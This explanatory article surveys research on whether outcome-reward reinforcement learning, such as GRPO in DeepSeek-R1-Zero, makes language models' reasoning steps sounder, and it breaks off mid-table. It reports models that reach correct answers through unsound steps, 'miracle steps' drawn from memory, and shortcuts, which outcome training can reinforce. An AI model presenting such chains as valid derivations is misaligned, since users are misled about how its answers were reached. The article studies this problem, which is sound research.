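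The theorem also assumes a group large enough for the averages to be stable. This assumption matters less, because a correct answer never has a negative advantage and a wrong one never has a positive advantage, whatever the group's size. The two averages therefore keep their signs in a group of 16, but they are noisier. If only 1% of a model's chains on a hard question are sound, 85% of such groups will contain no sound chain, and any correct answer in them will come from an unsound chain that training strongly reinforces.

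Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of sound chains "increases monotonically", meaning it never falls. This does not follow from the averages alone. The proof gives the direction of one simplified update on one question, but a real update for one question also changes what the model does on all the others, because the model uses the same weights for every question.

Even in an idealized case, the share of sound chains can stop rising well short of 100%. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of a response by a factor that depends only on its advantage. In the table, sound and unsound chains that reach the correct answer have the same advantage, so their ratio stays at 18 to 24. As the wrong answers disappear, accuracy rises to 100%, but the share of sound chains rises only from 20% to 43% (18 out of 42). Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$ to fall during training as accidental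 routes to the answer become rarer. Here it rises to 1, because the only unsound chains left are those that reach the correct answer.

Generalization from one question to another could raise that share. If the model learns general methods instead of separate responses, the failure of crossing out on 16/65 will also make the model less likely to use it on 16/64. The theorem treats each question separately, so it doesn't show whether this happens. The share did rise in Wen and colleagues' training run, but slowly, and many flawed chains remained late in training.

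### What changed in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's writing

The same algebra applies to visible features of the text. If long chains reach the right answer more often than short ones, training favors long ones. Wen and colleagues use this to explain why R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout its 10,400 training steps, which is the best-known change in that model. The explanation would also apply to other habits that tend to accompany correct answers.

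Responses grew longer partly because DeepSeek doubled the cap on their length, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, at step 8,200. Both length and accuracy jumped at that point. Liu and colleagues later compared R1-Zero with its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The average correct response had grown from 621 characters to 4,965, and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206. DeepSeek reports that accuracy on the hardest of MATH's five levels also rose during training, from about 55% to 90%.

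To measure rechecking, DeepSeek had three experts choose ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The total count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over the training run, while Liu and colleagues found that responses grew eightfold in length. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of responses, but it suggests that R1-Zero may not have rechecked much more often for a given amount of text.

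The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000, close to when the cap doubled. DeepSeek calls this sudden rise an "aha moment" and treats it as a distinct change in how the model reasons. As an example, DeepSeek gives a partly trained version's attempt to solve the equation $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. Partway through the algebra, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation.

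R1-Zero also sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain. DeepSeek thinks the likely cause is that the base model's training text was mostly in those two languages. A grader that checks only the answer and the layout does not penalize such mixing. When DeepSeek trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model without a reward for keeping to one language, the mixing got steadily worse. Adding a reward for the share of words in the target language stopped this. Mathematics scores stayed about the same, while coding scores fell slightly. Training with an outcome reward can therefore make a chain harder to read, even if the reasoning is no worse.

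DeepSeek-R1, the model the company released for general use, is weaker evidence of how reinforcement learning changes the form of reasoning, because DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of chains that people and another model had rewritten in a conversational first-person style. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 often writes "I". DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid style mostly reflects the company's engineering and could lead users to trust the model too much. R1 still sometimes mixes languages despite this training, according to Nature Asia's summary of the 2025 Nature version of the paper.

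According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, comments from Nature's reviewers led DeepSeek's team to describe the model in less human terms and to explain more about its training data. DeepSeek had trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on a large amount of mathematics and code, and on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not include those answers deliberately. The base model had therefore been trained on a lot of written-out reasoning before it was rewarded for correct answers.

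### Habits the base models already had

Liu and colleagues checked whether R1-Zero's rechecking was new by running its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on the 500 MATH questions. They counted a response as self-reflection only if it contained words such as "recheck" and GPT-4o-mini also judged it to be self-reflection. The base model produced a fair number of these responses without any reinforcement learning. In one, it broke off a calculation about Pascal's triangle with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they tested did the same. R1-Zero did it more often, so reinforcement learning increased a behavior that the base model already had.

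Reflection is also a poor sign of accuracy. For each question on which R1-Zero reflected at least once in eight attempts, Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Reflection could still be useful, because a model may reflect mostly when it is already having difficulty, as people do. But counting "wait" clearly does not measure reasoning. Conversely, *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes another group's replication of R1-Zero in which the model learned complex self-correction without any of the human-sounding exclamations.

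*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that some habits matter, because the researchers changed the habits and observed the effect. They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. Both models started poor at the game, but after 250 training steps Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only 30%.

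The researchers looked for four habits: checking results, abandoning an approach that fails, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. The researchers then briefly trained Llama to imitate Countdown solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen. Training Llama on solutions of equal length filled with placeholder text didn't help, and it stayed at 30% to 35%.

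Surprisingly, Llama learned just as well from solutions that showed the habits but got the wrong answer as it did from correct ones. The habits evidently mattered more than whether the examples were correct, at least at the start, because reinforcement learning could then select the attempts that worked. When the model had learned all four habits together, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking, while setting subgoals and working backward became less common. Gandhi and colleagues also found that training can only strengthen what already appears in successful responses, a limit that follows from GRPO's first step.

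Countdown is unusually well suited to this kind of learning because a model can test any attempt by doing the arithmetic, and an expression that equals the target is correct no matter how the model found it. Checking is much less decisive for a question about history or medicine, where the model may have only its own memory to check against. The experiment also shows why habits in the written reasoning are hard to interpret. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried combinations until one worked. A count of reflective phrases would have shown a decline, even though the model was still searching.

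How large the gains look also depends on what the base model can already do. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks. Before reinforcement learning, it averaged 0% with R1-Zero's prompt layout, 26.5% with the layout Qwen's developers recommend, and 38.2% when given only the question. Afterward it averaged 51.4%, a gain of 13 points over the question-only score but 25 over the score with the recommended layout. The same type of training raised Llama-3.2-3B only from 3.3% to 6.8%. A version with extra pre-training on mathematical questions and answers started near zero and reached 20.7%.

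Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, survey studies of the models' internal activity that support the same conclusion. Some of these studies found a direction in a base model's activations that corresponds to backtracking, before any reasoning training. Hu, Gu and colleagues interpret the research to mean that base models already have many of the abilities and that reinforcement learning teaches the models when to use them. On this reading, training starts with whatever the base model does, good and bad, and keeps what is associated with correct answers.

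### Whether the length is an artifact

The growth in length may instead be a side effect of how GRPO is computed. In its usual form, GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, which divides the advantage by the response's length. A wrong response with an advantage of −0.85 then gets a push of −0.0017 per token if it has 500 tokens, but only −0.00017 if it has 5,000. Because long wrong answers are discouraged less per token than short ones, training favors longer responses when the model is going to fail. When the model answers correctly, training favors shorter responses.

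Liu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a version of GRPO they call Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Under both versions, responses got longer as the reward rose. After the reward leveled off, responses kept getting longer with ordinary GRPO but not with Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy held up. So only some of the growth accompanied better answers, and the rest was a by-product of the formula. This by-product isn't limited to GRPO, because all five public PPO implementations that the team examined also divided by length, although PPO's own formula doesn't.

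Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *RL in Name Only* that when every token gets equal credit for a single final reward, the algorithm does little to work out which decisions led to success, as reinforcement learning usually does. The training is then close to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses, sorted by whether the answer was right. They tested this by training models to imitate their own correct responses and avoid their wrong ones, with equal weight on each.

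The two methods usually gave similar results. On grade-school word problems, Qwen3-8B reached 91.5% with the simpler method and 92.1% with GRPO, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached 83.7% and 82.4%, respectively. On Countdown, Qwen-2.5-1.5B reached 65.9% with the simpler method and 71.4% with GRPO. The largest gap favored the simpler method. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained on the word problems and tested on MATH-500, scored 49.4% with it and 34.0% with GRPO. Samineni and colleagues also use this account to explain why some models improve even when rewards are random.

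They attribute the growth in response length to giving every token equal credit, combined with the division by length. On Countdown, Qwen-2.5-1.5B's correct answers got only slightly longer under GRPO, while its wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer. When they trained the model only on its correct responses, length stayed roughly constant, which suggests that learning from failures drives the growth. But Dr. GRPO also gives every token equal credit, and it stopped most of the excess growth, so the division by length seems to be the real cause.

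This bias less clearly explains why R1-Zero's responses grew. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a unit and does not divide by its length, although the code may have differed. More importantly, the bias favors short correct answers, yet R1-Zero's correct answers became eight times longer. Some of that growth could come from habits learned on wrong answers, or from new successes on harder questions that need more work. But accuracy jumped when DeepSeek raised the length cap, which suggests that the extra length was at least partly useful. Growing responses are poor evidence of better reasoning in small models trained on short puzzles, but in R1-Zero they probably reflect some real extra work, though the added steps may not be valid.

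### Credit for particular tokens and steps

GRPO gives every part of a chain equal credit, from a decisive plan to a redundant "let me double-check." This looks crude because some parts clearly matter more than others. Hu and colleagues cite work which found that the sentences with the most influence on the final answer tended to set out a plan or deal with uncertainty. Most reflection only confirmed what the model had already concluded and rarely changed the answer.

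The survey also describes a training sequence that fits this unevenness. In the studies it covers, responses first got shorter while the model quickly mastered basic skills, then got longer as it slowly learned to connect them. In the second phase, the tokens that matter are those that start a plan or change direction, and the "aha moment" appears when the model learns to use them. One theoretical explanation is that early training keeps reinforcing good tokens that the model already produces often. The best choice may be a rare token, which isn't reinforced until the model happens to sample it in a successful response.

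PPO can give credit more precisely by training a second model, called a value model, to predict the final reward from a partial response. A token that raises the predicted reward can then earn more than one that does not. DeepSeek avoided this partly because of the extra computation, and partly because a long chain may later revise or contradict earlier steps, which makes its outcome hard to predict partway through. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO. It nearly caught up once DeepSeek changed a setting to make it rely on the actual final reward instead of the value model's later predictions. Samineni and colleagues found no benefit from PPO on word problems either, where Qwen3-8B reached 91.8%.

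Equal credit makes learning noisier and slower, but its errors average out. A stock phrase such as "let us now consider" appears in right and wrong responses alike, so over many groups the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. A token that makes a correct answer more likely appears more often in the right responses, so its probability rises overall. Liu and colleagues show mathematically that, without the two divisions, the update on average moves the model in the direction that raises the expected reward.

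Averaged over many responses, though, a token is reinforced according to how much it raises the chance of a correct final answer. This is the usefulness that Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish from validity. With more precise credit, training would identify the useful tokens sooner. On 16/64, it would soon reinforce crossing out the sixes more strongly than equal credit does, because that move reliably leads to 1/4. Penalizing the move on that question requires a process reward from a grader that judges whether the step follows.

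## Whether the steps become sounder

Only measurement can show whether training with an outcome reward makes the steps sounder. Much of that measurement grew out of a dispute over the cruder question of whether training lets a model solve problems its base model could not. If training only makes the model better at choosing among chains of reasoning it could already write, sound chains may become more common, but the model has not learned a new way to reason.

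### Many tries at the same problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and their RLVR-trained versions up to hundreds of tries at each problem. In mathematics, they mainly compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained by GRPO on school and competition problems. With one try per problem, the trained models did better. With more tries, the base models caught up with the trained models and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, which contains many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 tries.

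The measure here is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ responses has the correct final answer. To estimate it for one question, researchers sample $G$ responses, where $G$ is at least $K$, and count the $C$ correct ones:

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1-\frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $K$ responses picked at random from the $G$ are all wrong. A benchmark's score is the average over its questions.

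A hypothetical benchmark with two problems shows how a model that is worse on a single try can overtake a better one when both get more tries. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 20% of its tries and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. On a single try, the trained model scores 45% and the base model 11%. With nine tries per problem, the base model is ahead, 52% to 50%. With 256 tries, it solves both problems almost every time, while the trained model cannot get above 50%.

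Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model find correct chains more efficiently, but that the base model could already produce those chains. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model ever solved. In a training run of their own, first-try accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of questions solved at least once in 256 tries (Pass@256) fell. They also calculated, for only two problems, how probable the trained model's responses were under the base model, and found that they resembled the responses the base model was most likely to write.

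A 7-billion-parameter model can learn to solve more problems, so the ceiling does not come from the model's size. DeepSeek had trained another copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate R1's solutions, and that copy beat the base model at both small and large $K$. Reinforcing the model's own responses did not produce the same gain. Less varied sampling explains only part of the loss. When the researchers made the reinforcement-trained model's sampling as random as the base model's, it recovered a little but still fell behind. They left open whether much more training would lift a model past its base.

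### Requiring a sound chain as well

When $K$ is large, a model can get math problems right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times on each problem would score about 64%. A base model's guesses are presumably better than random, so a high Pass@1024 on this test may not reflect much reasoning.

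Wen and colleagues therefore count a response only if a judge also finds its chain of thought correct. If $D$ of the $G$ responses have both a correct answer and a sound chain, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1-\frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}.$$

Suppose 4 of 10 responses have the correct answer, but only one of the four has a sound chain of thought. Pass@5 is then $1-6/252$, or 98%, while CoT-Pass@5 is $1-126/252$, or 50%.

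They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it with a variant of GRPO. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate a newer version of R1, read each chain several times. The base model caught up on Pass@K, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed well ahead on CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every $K$ up to 1,024. The 2025 result is the better evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended, so it could not have memorized the answers.

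The two models differed little, however, on MATH-500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, because the base model found sound solutions within a few tries. These problems may be easy for it, or its training data may have contained them. Training brought no improvement on Minerva. DAPO's training questions were all mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and Wen and colleagues suspect that what the model learned did not carry over to physics questions with free-form answers. The evidence for a lasting gap therefore comes from two sets of 30 problems and one pair of models.

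This result also depends on the judge's accuracy, although not every error would favor the trained model. Suppose the judge accepts 5% of unsound chains, and the base model reaches the correct answer to a problem 40 times by luck. The judge then has an 87% chance of accepting at least one of those chains as sound. This kind of error mostly helps the base model, so it would shrink the gap. Rejecting sound chains is more worrying. A chain must also be complete to count as sound, so the judge might fail a base model's correct but terse solution. Part of the gap could then reflect thoroughness instead of better logic.

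Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing and read some chains by hand. Among grade-school problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its tries, the base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They also found that base models overtook trained ones in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. Guessing therefore cannot explain every case in which the base model catches up. Still, six AIME problems are too few to rule out the gap that Wen and colleagues found.

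A score at $K$ = 1,024 is also of little use to someone who asks a question once and gets one chain. The ratio $D/C$, the share of correct answers with sound chains, is more useful. Wen and colleagues tracked this share while repeating the DAPO training. Their run took over two weeks on 32 processors and reached about 44% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 50% for the original. The share rose from the earliest training steps onward, both on questions that the base model could sometimes solve and on those it had failed in all 64 attempts. On the harder questions, though, accuracy rose faster than the share did. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct responses still contained flawed reasoning.

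This is fairly good evidence for the hopeful view. An update that only reweighted existing responses by their final answers would leave the ratio of sound to unsound successes unchanged, as in the idealized case of 18 to 24. The share of successes with sound reasoning rose, so the model probably learned something on some questions that improved its reasoning on others. But the chains may only have become longer and more explicit, which would make them easier for the judge to approve.

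### Problems gained and problems lost

Other work from 2025 contradicts the strict claim that training never takes a model beyond its base. Wen and colleagues discuss ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), whose developers reported new reasoning patterns after training but also some loss in Pass@K. The developers suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped too soon for real exploration to begin. Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, a project in which training improved Pass@K for values of K up to 1,024. The trained model kept its lead over the base model on a recent set of programming problems, where the developers concluded that the base model was probably guessing.

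A total score can also hide gains and losses on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, a June 2026 paper, tracks the problems that a base model failed in all 256 tries. During ordinary RLVR training, a noticeable fraction of them became solvable, both on the training distribution and on a separate benchmark. Over time, these gains were increasingly offset as the model became unable to solve other problems. If a model learns to solve 10 new problems but can no longer solve 15 others, its Pass@256 falls.

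Some of this movement would occur without any training. A model that solves a problem once in 500 tries has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If it then gets another 256 tries, it has a 40% chance of solving the problem, which will seem to have moved from unsolvable to solvable. A more convincing result in the same paper is that total Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's when updates came only from questions labeled 0/8, presumably those with no correct answer in eight attempts. The choice of training questions therefore seems to affect whether the model can solve more or fewer problems after training.

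*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the problems a model may lose the ability to solve during training are those the base model solves only occasionally, which are also the ones where extra tries help most. A training method designed to protect these problems outperformed the standard one, mostly because the model could still solve problems it had solved before, rather than because it solved new ones. The results suggest that at least some of the narrowing is avoidable forgetting, though the experiments covered one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

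The most recent study, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026), tested 13 successive versions of the small open model OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues reported a decline. Bangera and Gupta still conclude that the model learned nothing new, because it could already solve almost every problem at the start, but that doesn't explain the rise in pass@256.

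They rely more on evidence from the model's internal activity. They planted mistakes in reasoning and trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect them. The probes' AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen flawed example above a sound one, stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout the model's training (0.5 is guessing). Another probe could tell early versions of the model from late ones at the final answer, with an AUROC of 0.93, but did little better than chance on the reasoning steps. This fits the view that training mainly changed how the model settles on an answer. But the run added only 3.3 points of accuracy, so it is a weak test of whether training can change how a model represents mistakes.

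Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can build reasoning paths it previously lacked by getting better at subtasks it can already solve. For example, if a base model gets each step of a 20-step derivation right 60% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the derivation only about once in 27,000 tries, even though it can already do every step. If training raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds about once in eight tries.

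A review from the same month, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the effect of training depends on what the base model can already do. On problems the base model already solves, training makes it better at selecting among the solutions it has. On problems just beyond its ability, training may produce new behavior. This account fits most of these results. Yue and colleagues' experiments show that RLVR can reduce the number of problems a model is able to solve, but they don't show that it always does. Even a model that learns no new methods may use its sound ones more consistently, so someone who sees only one response would be more likely to see sound reasoning.

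### Coherence in a very small model

Samineni and colleagues measured coherence, the absence of visible local errors, because checking whole chains for validity is impractical at scale. They used GRPO to train Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K. GPT-4o then translated each response into formal logic and checked it for false premises, misapplied rules, arithmetic mistakes and missing answer formatting. A model counted as coherent on a problem if at least one of its correct responses had none of these errors. The trained model was coherent on about 85% of the problems that it solved and the base model did not. On problems that both solved, it was coherent on up to 96%, a higher share than the base model.

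The 0% is true by definition, because a response with a wrong answer could not count as coherent. A base-model chain with five perfect steps and an error in the sixth gets the same score as one with no correct steps. The jump from 0% to 85% therefore mostly restates that the trained model solved problems the base model had failed. The definition also weakens Samineni and colleagues' claim that training improves coherence without necessarily producing correct solutions, because it gives no credit for coherence in a wrong solution.

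The comparison on problems that both models solved is fairer, but it depends on GPT-4o's labels. On a test set that people had labeled, GPT-4o was correct 57.8% of the time. The set had 25 responses for each of the four error types and 100 with no error, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 50%. GPT-4o had to name the type of error, and it was especially poor at noticing missing formatting, so it may be better at telling whether a response contains any error. Even so, it is too unreliable to support a precise figure like 96%. Some of the improvement could also come from the model learning to put its answer in the required box, which removes one type of error without changing the reasoning.

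### How a correct answer comes out of bad steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified unsound successes, then trained a model with rubric rewards to prevent them. For the classification, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with an outcome reward on about 9,000 mathematics problems. Four annotators then read four of the model's solutions to each of 170 problems and sorted the unsound successes into six types.

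| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by $x$ without ruling out $x=0$, but the solution is $x=2$ | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crosses out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests $n$ = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts a true rule for every $n$ | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct $x=1003$ after muddled working that does not lead to it | 21 |
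| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true of the largest one | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds $x=-5$ instead of 5, but the question asks for $\lvert x\rvert$ | 15 |

These types vary in seriousness. A student who forgets to rule out $x=0$ has usually understood the problem and might lose one mark. In miracle steps and numerical coincidences, which together make up about a third of the cases, the working does not support the answer at all.

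A single response can contain several types of flaw. In one problem, the model had to find all pairs of functions $f$ and $g$ that satisfy an equation. After two failed guesses, it proposed the correct pair, $f(n)=n$ and $g(n)=1$, without deriving it. It checked the equation only for $n=1$, then declared the pair a solution. While arguing that no other pair works, it calculated $f(f(n))$ as $n^2$ instead of $n$, which did not affect the answer.

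To find where the correct answer in a miracle step comes from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer immediately, with no written reasoning, and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct one for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other types of unsound success. On the AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, 64 different numbers picked at random would include the correct one only 6.4% of the time, so the model clearly has some information about the answer before it reasons.

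Mang and colleagues think memorization from pre-training is a likely cause. The model could have seen the problem with its answer, failed to reconstruct the solution, and jumped to the remembered answer. They rule out pure guessing because the recall rates were similar on OlympiadBench, where answers include formulas and functions. But the correct answer could appear among 64 candidates without having been memorized, since the model might recognize the type of problem and have a rough idea of the likely answers. The difference between 83% and 63% may also rest on few problems, since the annotators found only 21 miracle steps. Mang and colleagues accept that the link is a correlation. Testing the model on problems written after its training data ended would be a much better way to distinguish memory from estimation.

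They then tested stronger models, all released in 2025, on 32 problems that their own model had answered correctly at least once in 32 tries but never with sound reasoning. Each stronger model answered each problem once, and people graded the responses. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The researchers had chosen these problems because they tend to produce bad reasoning, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. o4-mini also tended to write very brief solutions, and some of its failures may be omitted steps rather than wrong ones. On one problem, Gemini and Claude identified a value that recurred in a sequence and stated without proof that the sequence repeated forever. On another, no model accounted for the different orders in which four points could lie on a line.

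### How often it happens

Estimates of how many correct answers rest on unsound reasoning range from a few percent to more than half. The 51.8% figure for olympiad problems comes from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), in which mathematicians with doctoral-level expertise checked solutions by twelve open Qwen and Llama models. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), graduate students with competition experience checked work by the open reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which proposes filtering out responses with poor steps during training, used Claude as the judge.

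Two studies cover newer models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first false step in solutions to 79 of the exam's physics questions. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looks for shortcuts in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and adds problems from science competitions.

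| Study | Models | Problems | Judge | Unsound share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Twelve open models from 2024 or earlier | Grade-school to olympiad mathematics | People | 3.5% to 51.8% |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | Claude | 26.28% |
| Mang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B after outcome-reward training | Competition mathematics | People | 38% (152 of 403) |
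| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B | Competition mathematics | People | 50.4% (59 of 117) |
| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very hard physics | People and models | 15.6% (24 of 154) |
| Ren and colleagues | Eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Very hard science and mathematics | Models, tested against experts | 8.2% to 44.1% (shortcuts) |

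Problem difficulty accounts for much of the spread in how often correct answers come from unsound reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found reasoning errors in 3.5% of solutions with correct answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. This rate rises with difficulty even if models have no greater tendency to guess. Suppose a sound chain gives the correct answer 90% of the time and an unsound one 10%. If 80% of a model's chains are sound, only 3% of its correct answers come from unsound chains. If 10% are sound, half of its correct answers come from unsound chains. The rate therefore depends on both the model and the problems, and it falls when the model improves or the problems get easier.

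The strictness of the grading matters nearly as much. Zheng and colleagues' annotators counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the validity of the solution. Guo and colleagues marked down reasoning with logical gaps or unjustified conclusions. In their set, the two models gave 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, none with sound reasoning. Such problems often have short answers that are easy to guess and hard to prove, like the pair of functions above. Yeadon and colleagues counted only false claims as errors, so they did not penalize plausible steps without proof or approaches that were tried and abandoned. Their 15.6% would probably be higher under the mathematics studies' rules.

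Ye and colleagues give an example in which a model's reasoning about a counterfeit-coin problem is clearly unsound. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one has the wrong weight. The model began by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins, and assumed that genuine coins would balance. Genuine coins would put 3 grams on one side and 8 on the other, so its deductions were invalid. It still gave the correct minimum number of weighings, which is 2.

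Ren and colleagues' category of shortcuts only partly overlaps with unsound reasoning. It includes guessing a formula and fitting its constants, or recalling an answer and checking it against one condition, but it also includes some logically complete solutions. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated the number's sixth root, searched nearby for primes and multiplied them until it got the right product. The researchers count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a whole number can have only one prime factorization, so finding six consecutive primes with the right product proves that the answer is correct.

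The rates also depend on the judge. Ren and colleagues' panel of models missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions. The researchers describe their rates as lower bounds because missed shortcuts outnumbered false alarms. But the rates may not be lower bounds for strong models, which probably take fewer shortcuts. If only 10% of a model's correct answers were shortcuts, a panel with those error rates would flag about 21%, which is the figure for GPT-5.5. The panel may make fewer false alarms on ordinary solutions, since the sample that experts checked deliberately included many suspicious ones. Mang and colleagues' automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also too harsh, since human graders considered 93 of the 388 solutions it flagged to be sound.

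When Yeadon and colleagues gave eight model judges the reference answer, the judges caught many more errors in solutions with wrong answers but were no better at catching errors in solutions with correct answers. People also find it hard to agree on such errors. Human annotators and a separate debate between two models agreed on whether a solution contained an error in only 79% of cases, and the lead author had to decide the label for 16 of the 24 solutions with correct answers but flawed working.

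Despite these problems, shortcuts clearly contribute to reported scores. Ren and colleagues told three leading models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline any question they couldn't solve rigorously. Under the strictest instruction, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. It fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, when only answers without shortcuts were counted, so most of the lost score came from answers the panel had flagged for shortcuts.

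The rates in the table do not show how reinforcement learning changed a model's steps, because the studies did not take the same measurements on the model before training. DeepSeek-R1 may write many unsound solutions and still be much sounder than its base model. Ren and colleagues come closest to showing a trend for commercial models, because they used the same outside judge to compare successive versions. Shortcuts became less common from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, while accuracy rose. Claude Opus improved in the same way from version 4.5 to 4.7, but version 4.8 took more shortcuts and was less accurate. The improvements are encouraging, but they cannot be credited to graded answers alone, because developers change much besides the reinforcement learning between versions.

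## Rewarding the steps themselves

An outcome reward is the same for crossing out the sixes as for dividing by 16, so an obvious remedy is to grade the steps as well. A grader can compare the model's intermediate results with a stored solution, or a person or language model can judge the reasoning. A proof checker can also be used, which accepts an argument only if every line follows under the rules of a formal language. Each approach has had some success, but a crude process reward can leave the reasoning worse than an outcome reward does, even while the answers become more accurate.

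### What human labels showed

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. One version learned by imitating the dataset's written solutions, which supervises the process because it prescribes every step. Another started with five worked examples in its prompt and wrote 96 solutions to each question. The researchers trained it to imitate the solutions with correct final answers, then repeated the cycle. Unlike GRPO, this method ignores failed attempts instead of penalizing them.

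The researchers also trained two judges. One learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the correct answer. The other learned from labels for 9,856 steps, which people supplied by marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. In some runs, the model imitated the attempts a judge scored highest instead of every attempt with a correct answer. At test time, the model again wrote 96 solutions per question, and either a majority vote or a judge picked one. People then checked the steps in 200 solutions with correct answers from each version of the model.

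| How the model learned | What picked the solution at test time | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its own correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
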